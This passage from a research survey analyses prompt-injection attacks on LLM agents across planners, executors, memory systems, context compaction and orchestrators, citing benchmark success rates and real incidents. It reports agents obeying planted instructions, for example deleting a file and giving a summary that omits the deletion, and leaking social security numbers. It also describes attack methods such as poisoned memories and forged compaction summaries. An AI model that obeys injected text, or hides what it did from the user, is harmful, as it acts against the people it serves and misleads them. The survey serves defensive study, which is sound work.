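Results from 2026 are mixed. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) restarted AgentDojo agents from the moment they first read an injection, with reasoning on and off. Anthropic made a similar comparison in its system card for Claude Opus 5, using attackers who could refine their attacks. The table gives attack success rates. The rates for Claude are without extra safeguards.

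| Model and setting | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, four AgentDojo suites | 42% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and messaging | 62% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 6% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 17.44% | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, graphical interface | 6.04% | 2.25% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.41% | 0.56% |
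| Claude Opus 5, browser | 4.30% | 3.70% |

Reasoning helped Opus 4.8 in coding and hurt it in the browser, so its effect doesn't depend on the model alone. The two settings differed in both tasks and attacks. Reasoning made little difference for Opus 5 in either setting. Jia and colleagues started every model in the table from histories that Qwen3-8B had produced without reasoning, so Gemini and Nemotron might behave differently in runs they had begun themselves.

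Averages can also hide large differences between attacks. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) found that attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time against reasoning models and 45.53% against comparable models without reasoning. But the reasoning models did up to 32 points worse on one type of attack and 29.8 points better on another. The OpenAI study found that attacks succeeded more often when a model reasoned for an unusually long time, which suggests that an attacker may benefit from leading the model into unproductive thought.

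Reasoning may help less against an attacker who prepares for it. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a separate attacker against each version of Qwen3-8B it tested. Against a version fine-tuned without examples of reflection, attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time whether reasoning was on or off. *SecInfer* (2025) found that existing methods of using more compute at inference time gave only limited protection against injection.

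Longer reasoning is riskier still if the model can call tools before it has finished. Wu, Xiang and colleagues checked whether planted instructions appeared in the reasoning, even when the final answer ignored them. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases with none in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens. A planted instruction in the reasoning does no harm if the model rejects it before acting, but a tool call made partway through may take effect before the model corrects itself.

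## Planners and executors

A planner sets out the steps before the executor takes any of them, so one bad plan can misdirect everything that follows. Several studies therefore treat the planner as the weakest component. Most of their evidence comes from tests in which the attacker could already write to the planner, so it does not show how often hostile content in a web page or email reaches the planner.

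### The PEAR benchmark

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two roles under attack on 84 user tasks adapted from AgentDojo: 14 in banking, 17 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel and 33 in office work.

The planner receives the user's request, a description of the environment and a list of tools. It can inspect the environment but not change it, and it returns a list of tool calls with their arguments. The executor has the tools that can change the environment. Its system prompt tells it to follow the planner's steps in order without skipping any. The executor then reports to the planner, which can revise the plan.

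On ordinary tasks, a weak planner lowered the completion rate more than a weak executor did. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash as executor, the system completed around 50% of tasks. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, it completed only about 30%, even when the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash was the executor.

For the injection tests, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 attacker goals for each setting. Half were harmful actions, such as changing the user's bank password, and half were privacy leaks, such as emailing the user's contacts to a stranger. They paired every goal with every user task in the same setting, making 1,680 combinations, and placed the hostile text in one of five positions. The table gives the ASRs for the harmful actions.

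| Where the attacker writes | Who reads it next | GPT pair | Gemini pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner start: the planner's first input | Planner | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Executor start: the planner's message to the executor | Executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| Executor end: the executor's report to the planner | Planner | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Planner's system prompt | Planner | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| Executor's system prompt | Executor | 70.9% | 85.2% |

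Despite its name, the executor-end attack targets the planner, which reads the text next. In the GPT pair, every attack on the planner's input therefore did better than every attack on the executor's input. In the Gemini pair, the executor-end attack did worst, perhaps because it arrives after the executor has finished and succeeds only if the planner starts another round.

### How far the results support "the planner is weakest"

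Dong and colleagues conclude that attacks on the planner do more damage because its errors spread to every later step. The GPT results fit this conclusion well, but the Gemini results barely do, with a gap of 3 points between the two start positions and none between the system prompts.

The choice of models in the two pairs could explain this. The GPT pair used GPT-5-mini as planner and the smaller GPT-5-nano as executor, so its gap reflects both the role and the model. The other pair used Gemini 2.5 Flash for both roles, and there was almost no gap for harmful actions. But the role still seems to matter for privacy leaks, where writing to the Gemini planner's system prompt succeeded 76.8% of the time and writing to the executor's succeeded 63.2% of the time. Many of the leaks require collecting information from several places before sending it, which a planner may organise better.

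The attacks were also worded differently. In messages to the GPT models, the hostile text was written as an extra requirement from the user. For harmful actions, the Gemini version was presented as an override from the security team and included directions for finding valid targets and handling failed steps. Those directions may have given the Gemini executor the help that a GPT executor could get only from a plan. The benchmark can't separate the effect of the directions from the effect of using different models.

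### Why executors follow hostile plans

Only the executor can carry out a harmful action in PEAR. When the attack starts at the planner, the executor receives it after the planner has rewritten it as a plan. The GPT system's attack success rate in this setting was 82.0%, so its executor, GPT-5-nano, must have carried out hostile steps in at least that share of runs. When the attacker instead added the text directly to an honest planner's message, GPT-5-nano carried out the attack less often, in 60.6% of runs.

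There are two likely reasons. The executor's system prompt tells it to obey the plan, and the plan names the exact tool and arguments, which a small model might otherwise get wrong. Similarly, the policy model in the previous section's reflexion agent followed hostile advice from the evaluator much more often than it followed hostile captions.

Arora and colleagues saw the same compliance with harmful requests from users. In one set of runs on the Magentic framework, they classified 66.37% of outcomes as cases where no agent recognised or refused the request. They attribute this partly to the design, in which the system sets a plan and then carries it out without re-checking its purpose.

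This makes it hard to blame the planner alone. The attack that starts at the planner has to get past both components, so hardening either one gives the same gain. A developer could train the planner to ignore injected goals or have the executor check each step against the user's request. That check would also help against attacks that start at the executor.

### Whether hostile content reaches the planner

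PEAR gives the attacker access to internal messages or system prompts, which someone who can only edit a web page doesn't have. Its figures therefore measure how much damage results if a component is compromised, which is the third sense of "weakest". To estimate the risk from a web page, we also need to know how often its text reaches each component.

Suppose hostile text reaches the executor in 50% of runs and the planner in only 5%. At the GPT success rates of 60.6% for attacks that start at the executor and 82.0% for those that start at the planner, the executor route would succeed in 30.3% of runs and the planner route in 4.1%. The planner route is more dangerous only if hostile text reaches the planner at least 74% as often as it reaches the executor (60.6 ÷ 82.0). For the Gemini pair, the threshold is 96%. These figures are rough because the executor would probably obey a web page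 less often than a message from the planner, which carries more authority.

In many systems the executor is the first to read untrusted content, and an attack can succeed without misleading the planner. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for Python advice from a page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. The first worker agent fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the advice. A second worker, assigned to verify the answer, fetched the same page and carried out the same instruction. The orchestrator accepted both answers and gave the user a confident summary that didn't mention the deletion. A better planner could have noticed the problem afterwards, but it could have prevented the first deletion only by restricting what the worker was allowed to do.

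A planner that finishes its plan before any component reads untrusted content is hard for an attacker to reach (see the section on defences). But planners often need a record of what the executor found, and that record can contain an attacker's text. In a separate test without attacks, Dong and colleagues gave a GPT-5 planner a record of the earlier steps in its task. With GPT-5-mini as executor, the share of tasks completed rose from 69.5% to 86.6%. Giving the executor its own record as well brought no further improvement.

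Some systems expose the planner to hostile content from the start. In the robot system from *When Prompts Control Robots*, the shared context goes to the planner, the actor that chooses movements, and the verifier that checks progress, so text placed in the robot's view reaches all three at once.

Current models are still vulnerable when this happens. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) tested attacks that present the attacker's goal as a fact about the state of a robot's surroundings. On average, they produced a hostile plan 99.12% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 97.04% with Qwen-3.6-Plus and 79.06% with GPT-5.6-luna. The share of attacks that the robot carried out did not rise in proportion, because a hostile plan can fail when an object is out of reach or an earlier step hasn't been done. A software agent has fewer such obstacles. If it has permission to send emails, a hostile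 plan to send one will usually work.

Wang (2026), in *PlanFlip*, makes the strongest claim that the planner is the weakest component. The attacks are disguised as tool outputs or retrieved documents, so they don't require access to internal messages. Wang argues that one injection into the planner can change all n steps of a plan, whereas an injection into a single tool call changes at most 1/n of them. But the 1/n limit follows from Wang's definition of the comparison, which counts only the step under attack. If the first step of a plan is to look up a bank account number, a false result can misdirect every payment that follows.

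The paper's success rates also need care because Wang counts an attack as successful when a critic, running on the same model as the planner, reports that the plan has drifted or become unsafe. GPT-5 had the highest rate of the nine models at 68%, which Wang takes as evidence that capable models are more vulnerable. It could equally mean that GPT-5 was better at noticing that its plan had changed. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B had rates near zero, yet judges based on other models found that their plans had moved away from the user's goal. The experiment shows that documents can alter plans, but its 68% is not comparable with the 82.0% in PEAR.

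### Compromised agents in different roles

In *PEAR* the attacker adds text to an honest agent's input, whereas Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) made one agent malicious in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*. They built five simulated multi-agent systems and a set of 238 harmful actions. In each run, the malicious agent had secret instructions to keep doing its normal job while persuading another agent to perform one of these actions.

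Compromised agents that assign work generally did the most harm. In a simulated software company, a compromised CEO agent got the programmer to take the harmful action in 83.3% of cases. The rate was 22% to 28% when the compromised agent was the designer, reviewer or tester, and 5.6% when it was the agent that handled files.

Part of the CEO's advantage comes from the company's structure. Every other agent can message only the CEO, so a compromised tester has to persuade the CEO before anything reaches the programmer. The travel-planning system allows a fairer comparison because any agent there can message any other.

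| Compromised agent | Weather agent is the target | Messaging agent is the target | Ticketing agent is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 100% | 76.9% | 36.4% |
| Recommender | 33.3% | 34.6% | 27.3% |
| Weather agent | – | 38.5% | 27.3% |
| Messaging agent | 66.7% | – | 27.3% |
| Ticketing agent | 66.7% | 53.8% | – |

The planner still did best against every target, so its role seems to give it authority beyond what its connections provide. Some of its leads are weaker evidence than others, though. The ticketing percentages are consistent with 11 harmful actions, and if that was the number, the planner led there by only one action.

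The order was different in a simulated newspaper, where a compromised writer succeeded in 93.9% of cases when the target was one of the editors, slightly ahead of the chief editor at 87.9%. An agent in such a system can cause harm by controlling the product as well as by giving orders. The writer produces the article, so it can include the hostile sentence itself and needs an editor only to approve the text.

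Nöther and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker who could only put a fixed, blunt command into a tool's output. The overall ASR for Llama-3.1-70B was 30.9%, against 81.7% with compromised agents. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 81.7% counts an action as a success if compromising any one of the agents achieved it. In the personal-assistant system, corrupted tools succeeded more often than compromised agents for four of the six models tested both ways. For Qwen3, the ASR was 73.5% with corrupted tools and 20.4% with compromised agents. Compromising an agent is therefore not always more effective than feeding it bad data, even though it requires much more access.

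Ranking attacks by success rate and by harm can also give different orders. In a six-agent system tested in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks that spread through the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time. But the paper rates the orchestrator attacks as having the highest impact per success, because they turn one compromised agent into a failure of the whole system.

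### Rankings in other kinds of system

No single ranking of components holds across these systems, and studies that divide an agent in other ways add further candidates for the weakest. *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on perception, communication and reasoning. The target system answers questions about images using a master agent, six specialist agents and 13 tools. An attack succeeds if it causes a wrong answer to a question the system would otherwise have answered correctly.

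The paper concludes that the reasoning layer is the most fragile. Against agents running Qwen2.5-VL-7B in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, inserting false reasoning steps succeeded 78.3% of the time. The best attack on communication succeeded 65.0% of the time, and the best on perception 60.8%. With GPT-4o, the rates were 65.0% for reasoning, 49.0% for communication and 43.2% for perception.

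Grouping Zhou and colleagues' attacks differently could change which layer is weakest. They include fake tools and altered role descriptions in the reasoning layer, but other studies would assign these to the tools and the system prompt. Fake tools, at 76.7%, did nearly as well as false reasoning steps. Altered role descriptions did much worse in some settings, and with GPT-4o they did worse than every communication attack.

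Even with the paper's own grouping, the order changed when the agents planned before solving the problem. For both Qwen models, the most successful attack was then a communication attack that left agents waiting for each other. It succeeded 71.8% and 66.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% and 64.3% for the best reasoning-layer attacks.

The reasoning layer's high rates may also simply reflect where the attack starts. An attacker who can write directly into an agent's reasoning has fewer components to get past before the final answer, while an error introduced by altering an image must survive captioning, discussion and reasoning. The results therefore show the value of access to the reasoning, but don't establish that reasoning handles hostile input worse than perception does. Successful reasoning attacks also didn't spread more widely than successful perception attacks. Several agents made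 matching errors in 58.4% of the failures caused by reasoning attacks, compared with 58.8% for perception attacks.

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ranked an agent's inputs instead of its components, using more recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They altered one of four inputs at a time: the user's request, the written procedures for the task, the context carried over from earlier steps, or the tool descriptions. Each alteration removed information, added something irrelevant or introduced an error. They made 12 altered versions of each of 50 tasks, 25 from each of two benchmarks.

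The written procedures were the most damaging input on APEX-Agents, which covers professional work in banking, consulting and law. On Toolathlon, which involves long sequences of tool calls across ordinary applications, the user's request did the most damage, mainly when information was missing. This comparison covers five of the ten models. The models' rankings on the two benchmarks were also nearly unrelated. Kimi K3 lost 2.5% of its score on APEX-Agents, the least of any model, but 28.1% on Toolathlon.

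These alterations were faults, not hostile instructions, and the usual attacker could cause only some of them. A stranger can't delete a sentence from the user's request, so the worst result on Toolathlon has little bearing on prompt injection. The result on APEX-Agents is more relevant, because an attacker may be able to edit a shared policy document or an instruction file that the agent loads. Xu and colleagues also examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed only after an alteration. In 27 of them, the model never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and it never raised the possibility that someone had changed its inputs in any of the 30. An attacker who alters a procedure without adding an obvious command could likewise escape notice, whether a planner or an executor reads it.

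## Memory, summaries and messages between agents

An agent that ignores a hostile instruction may still copy it into its notes, a summary of a long conversation or a message to another agent, and a later model call may obey it. Rewriting the text along the way can end the attack by removing the instruction, but it can also remove only the signs that a stranger wrote it, which makes the attack harder to recognise.

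### How stored text acts later

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe an agent's memory with two operations. Let xₜ be the user's request in session t, τₜ the full record of that session and Mₜ the contents of memory afterwards. Before the session, the memory system retrieves

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

and puts it in front of the request. After the session, it updates the memory:

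Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ).

The retrieval step ρ may search for the stored entries most similar to the request. The update U may extract facts, rewrite old entries or link them together. Hostile text becomes part of τₜ as soon as the agent reads it, even if the agent doesn't act on it, so U can store it and ρ can return it many sessions later.

In one example, an email falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might store the statement as a preference and forward every later invoice too.

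*The Promptware Kill Chain* distinguishes two ways stored text can return to an agent. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text sits in a mailbox or document store and takes effect only when a query retrieves it. In retrieval-independent persistence, it sits in memory that the software loads into every session, such as ChatGPT's saved memories. When one agent hands work to another, the message delivers the text whether or not the second agent searched for anything.

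### Following a token through two agents

Wang's *Kill-Chain Canaries* tested where along this path hostile text disappears. Each planted instruction told the agent to send a report to the attacker's address and contained a unique token, the word SECRET followed by eight random characters. Software searched every tool call for the token and recorded which of four stages it reached. The token was exposed if it appeared in a tool result, persisted if an agent wrote it to memory, relayed if a second agent read it there, and executed if it appeared in an outgoing call. The study covered 950 runs with five models, including 256 text runs without an attack for comparison.

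In the relay test, agent A fetched a poisoned web page and wrote a summary to memory. Agent B, running on the same model, read the summary and sent a report. Two other tests used a single agent, which read either a poisoned record already in memory or a poisoned tool result.

| Model | Relay: token survived the memory write | Poisoned memory: attack succeeded | Poisoned tool result: attack succeeded |
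|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 20 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

All five models were exposed to the hostile text in every attacked text run, so the differences between them arose after exposure. In a later set of runs with PDFs, GPT-5-mini never opened the files. In the relay, the outcome depended on whether the token reached memory. It did in 19 runs, and in all 19 it also appeared in an outgoing call. The two Claude models let the token through in 0 of 40 combined runs, though their true rate could still be as high as about 8%.

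DeepSeek's results depended entirely on the channel, so a developer who tested only one would have measured an attack success rate of either 0% or 100%. Wang suggests that DeepSeek trusts stored records less than live tool results. But in nine of the study's PDF runs, DeepSeek read hostile text from memory and put the token in its report every time, which counts against this explanation. The wording of the planted record may have mattered more than where it was stored.

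The payloads were undisguised commands, and every run used the same kind of task, summarising a document and emailing the result. The token is also an imperfect marker, because an agent could leave it out of a summary but keep the meaning of the instruction, and the test would count that summary as clean. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a stored memory need not copy the attacker's words, as long as their meaning remains available later.

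The token can also survive after the instruction stops working. In three PDF runs, GPT-4o-mini wrote the token to memory, and a second GPT-4o-mini agent read it but did not pass it on. When DeepSeek wrote the memory instead, the GPT-4o-mini agent reading it passed the token on in all three runs. Wang suggests this happened because DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it.

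### Filtering at the write or at the read

Wang recommends putting a resistant model wherever agents write to shared memory, arguing that Claude filters hostile text when it writes but not when it reads. The evidence about reading comes from three runs in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the memory and Claude Haiku 4.5 read it. The token appeared in Haiku's report in two of the three (95% confidence interval 21% to 94%). Haiku's job was to report what the memory contained, so it may have quoted the hostile text without obeying it. Wang checked 22 successful text runs by hand and found no model that had quoted the token while refusing, but the results table lists 49 successes, and the check did not include these three runs, which used PDFs.

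*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a much larger experiment. It tested six models with documents that try to make an assistant save a false memory about its user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. Writing, retrieval and use were measured separately. In 200 attempts to plant memories that would affect tool use, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the false memory 6.5% of the time, while the other models wrote it 67.0% to 97.0% of the time. But when a false memory was already in its context and related to the task, Sonnet acted on it 60% of the time, not far below the 79% to 89% of the others.

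This may be because Sonnet has more evidence of the attack when it writes to memory, rather than because it is more careful then. The document it is processing contains a suspicious request to save something, whereas the memory it later reads is one plausible sentence about the user, and nothing in that sentence shows that it is false. It is therefore better to catch the attack when the memory is written.

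A particular attack can succeed far more often than 6.5% of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues took attacks that had already succeeded and tried them by hand on public web interfaces, where Sonnet saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. The software around the model also matters. GPT-5.5 saved almost every false memory under a setup modelled on ChatGPT and fewer under setups modelled on Claude and Gemini.

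Whether to harden the writer or the reader also depends on the shape of the graph. Wang's relay has one of each in series, so hardening either gives the same gain. If one agent writes and ten read, a clean write protects all ten readers. Hardening the reader is more efficient when ten agents write and one reads, because one writer that lets hostile content through is enough to poison the store.

### What memory systems do with hostile text

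In Wang's relay, the model chose what to write, but many memory systems automatically process a record of every session. Yang and colleagues compared five of these systems. They added one hostile passage to one tool result in the first session, then let an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary tasks. The main test used 93 series of 3 to 35 sessions, built from AgentDojo tasks. A judge model counted the passage as stored if it survived verbatim, paraphrased or in part. This avoids the main weakness of searching for an exact token, which can miss paraphrased content.

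| System and what it stores | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Obeyed when retrieved | Later tasks affected | The same, with a tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM, linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti, a graph of relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta, memory in layers | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0, extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
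| Memora, linked facts and episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

In every row, the share of later tasks affected equals the retrieval rate times the rate at which agents obeyed the retrieved passage. Yang and colleagues checked every later session to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved, so this match means nearly all successful attacks occurred in sessions that had retrieved the passage.

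Four of the systems stored the passage almost every time, so their write step offered little protection. They differed much more in what they retrieved. Graphiti kept the text but usually returned short facts about how things were related. In one banking run, it had stored the full passage, but the facts it returned for the query left the passage out. Mem0 was the only system whose write step stopped many attacks, probably because it uses a model to extract facts and discards the rest.

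For the tuned attacks, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the passage for each memory system over several rounds. With Letta, tuning raised the retrieval rate by only 7 points, but it raised the rate at which the agent obeyed the retrieved text from 23.6% to 64.1%. Tuning also made some attacks less visible at first. With Graphiti, it lowered the attack's success rate in the session where the agent first read the passage from 23.1% to 4.3%, yet the tuned attack affected at least one later session in 30.1% of runs. The tuned attack would therefore have looked weaker than the untuned one in a test that ended after the first session.

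Hostile text also multiplied inside memory. With A-MEM and a tuned attack, about 63% of the retrievals that returned hostile text included an entry that had become hostile after the original write. These entries came from what the agent said and did under the influence of earlier hostile entries, or from the memory system rewriting older ones. The agent wasn't saving its old notes again, because the benchmark keeps retrieved text out of later writes. A model may take several matching entries for an established practice.

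Which system was most vulnerable depended on what was already in memory. A tuned attack had its highest success rate against Letta, and in longer series that mixed different kinds of task, that rate stayed near 15% even more than 30 sessions after the attack. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the success rate against Letta fell to zero. Under the same conditions, the attack affected only 5.3% of later tasks with Memora, but it affected at least one task in 45.2% of the series.

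Attackers can make a false memory more likely to be retrieved by writing it about the same subject as the task they want to influence. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a separate model that selected relevant memories returned the false ones about tool use in 94% to 98% of tasks on a related subject and 13% to 18% of unrelated tasks. A false memory about file exports will therefore mostly appear when the user exports files.

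### Compressing a long conversation

Agents rewrite long conversations in a similar way within a single session, a process called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that in most popular agents, a model follows a fixed prompt to write the summary that replaces the conversation.

Compaction can lose the user's restrictions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. An agent can recover much of the task by re-reading its files, but a rule such as "don't touch the production database" may exist only in the conversation. Some developers explicitly request such rules in the summary. According to *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the Pi agent's summary prompt has a section for constraints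 and preferences, while a general prompt from Anthropic lists items such as the current state and next steps.

Compaction can also give an attacker's text more authority. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the software inserted the summary as a user message. This matters for tools such as Progent, which derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request and blocks everything else, because the latest user message after a compaction is the summary.

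In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user didn't ask for it. A summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent derives a new policy from the summary that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

Stronger models avoid this mistake. When GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries, they marked the injected instruction as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number. But they rarely marked an account number that appeared as ordinary data. In a second test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said, and the notice contained a different number. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The policy derived from the summary allowed payment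 to the number in the notice in 290 of 320 cases. When GPT-5.5 derived the policy, the rate was 59%. A policy derived from the user's own messages never allowed it. An agent using the summary's policy paid the attacker in 33 of 80 episodes.

Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't solve this problem. Consider any system that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote which part. Let P_L be the distribution of what it reads when a legitimate source wrote the notice, and P_A the distribution when an attacker did. If the system approves the payment with probability p_L in the first case and p_A in the second, then

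p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The inequality holds because the system's decision depends only on the text, so its decisions can't differ more than the texts do. If the attacker copies the landlord's style perfectly, the distance is 0, and a system that approves 95% of genuine notices approves 95% of forged ones. An injected command is easier to catch because genuine notices don't contain commands to the model. Telling forged notices from genuine ones requires a record of their source, which the next section discusses.

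Leaving the attacker's details out of the summary doesn't fully solve the problem either. Of 410 banking policies derived from summaries that omitted the attacker's account number, 78 still allowed the attacker's transfer, mostly because they didn't limit who could receive money. The agent could then get the number by re-reading the poisoned item.

These failures partly reflect Fei and colleagues' choice to have Progent derive its policy for every request. Progent normally does this once per session, before any compaction. They changed it because the fixed policy let agents complete the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 under the changeable one. At least one developer has already acted on the underlying problem. Since 15 October 2026, the component that reviews Codex's actions has treated summaries as the assistant's words. When Fei and colleagues altered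 a summary to say that the user wanted the attacker paid, the earlier version of this component approved 5 of 33 payments and the new version approved none.

### Leaks through an orchestrator

Messages between agents raise the same question of authorship. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a company assistant in which an orchestrator passes work to a database agent and an email agent. The database has a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers. The database agent can read the private table only when the person asking has the right privileges. The attacker lacks those privileges but can put text in the public table's department-name field.

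The attack starts when a privileged user asks which department Mark works in. The database agent finds the hostile text while looking up the answer. It fetches the social security numbers and returns them to the orchestrator, with an instruction to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator passes both to the email agent, which sends the numbers. The access controls worked as designed but didn't stop the attack, because it ran with the privileges of the user who asked the question.

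Five models were tested, each running all the agents through 3,000 attacked queries. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in every 4 to 9 queries, depending on the size of the database and whether the attacker knew its structure. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked them once in 9 to 20 queries, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked them once in 500 queries in one setting and never in the others. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them. All five models date from 2025, so current models probably leak at different rates.

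When models were mixed, the leak rate depended heavily on which model read the attacker's text first. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini in the other roles, the system leaked once in 6 to 16 queries. With the roles reversed, it leaked at most once in 84 queries, and never in four of six settings. In the first arrangement, the GPT-4.1-mini database agent had paraphrased the attacker's instruction, and the orchestrator saw no sign of an attack in the paraphrase. Similarly, Wang and Mannby's orchestrator accepted forged evidence in a weaker agent's report that it would have rejected in the original files.

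In another test, Naik and colleagues removed the email agent and changed the attacker's goal to copying the private data into the public table. A GPT-4.1 database agent leaked once in 167 to 250 queries when working alone, and once in 42 to 63 when working under an orchestrator. An orchestrator that only passed messages along could not have caused this increase. It may have sent the hostile request back to the database agent as its own instruction, giving the attack a second chance and more authority. The effect isn't general, since Gemini leaked slightly less often with an orchestrator. Claude Sonnet 4, which had resisted every attack by email, never leaked in this test without an orchestrator but leaked once in 78 to 500 queries with one.

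### Defences that watch a different channel

Text that moves between tool results, memory and messages can bypass a defence that covers only one of them. Wang tested a keyword filter on memory writes, a model that checks outgoing tool queries, spotlighting (which wraps outside text in markers to show that it is data) and all three together. None of these lowered the attack success rate, which was 100% for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek in the relay and poisoned-tool tests. Wang concludes that each defence covered a channel the attack didn't use.

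This explanation fits some of the failures. The query checker examined what the agent sent out, but the hostile text came in with the tool results. The memory filter was irrelevant when an agent went straight from a poisoned tool result to sending an email. In the relay, though, the hostile text did pass through a memory write, and the filter still missed it. The same filter stopped all six PDF attacks on DeepSeek, which had always succeeded without it, so its keywords may have matched the PDF text but not the relay text. The explanation may not fit spotlighting either. Wang describes the markers as surrounding tool results, where the attack arrived, so the models probably received the marked text and followed it anyway.

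Compaction is a clearer example of mismatch. Fei and colleagues gave an agent the same summary in two positions. The agent made the attacker's transfer in 5 of 64 episodes when the summary was a tool result inside spotlighting markers, and in 34 of 64 when it was a user message, which is where compaction normally puts it and where spotlighting adds no markers.

In systems such as Mem0, a separate process saves facts to memory after the conversation, so a check on the assistant's replies misses the step where hostile content could be saved. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measured an average attack success rate of 50.46% for memory attacks on two agents and found that existing defences against prompt injection covered these attacks only partly. The attacks succeeded more often when an agent read and wrote memory more readily.

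A defense that guards the right channel can still fail. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to write system-prompt rules against saving memories from outside documents. Kimi K2.6 saved 95.0% of false preferences and beliefs without the rules and 6.2% with them, but 64.6% when an attacker adapted to the rules. A later section discusses isolating untrusted memory, which doesn't rely on the model to follow such rules.

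### Spread in demonstrations and in real incidents

*The Promptware Kill Chain* documents these methods in commercial products, using 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. It divides attacks into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation (getting the model past its safety rules), reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and the final harm. Lateral movement, meaning spread to another agent, application or user, occurs in none of the three cases from 2023, 3 of the 12 from 2024 and 8 of the 21 since then. In the paper's case table, 17 of the 36 cases involve persistence, but only six of those also involve lateral movement. No case includes more than five of the seven stages.

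Most of these cases are demonstrations by researchers. In Morris II, from March 2024, an email containing a hostile instruction sits in the mailbox that an email assistant searches when it drafts replies. When the assistant retrieves the email, it copies the instruction into outgoing mail, where the next person's assistant can pick it up. In ZombAI, from October 2024, a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction to keep fetching new commands from GitHub, so the attacker could change the commands later. AgentHopper, from December 2025, spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories.

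Such demonstrations show that a route exists in a particular system, but not that criminals use it. The number of stages may also be growing because researchers have to demonstrate something new to attract attention.

Real losses can come from much simpler attacks. In November 2024, on the 482nd attempt, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The attacker wrote to the agent directly and needed neither memory nor a second agent.

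There is better evidence that companies are trying to poison assistants' memory for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found that "Summarize with AI" buttons on some websites contained hidden instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The instruction is part of the link, so clicking the button submits it as a prompt. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts, so it is weak evidence of how many assistants saved the instruction.

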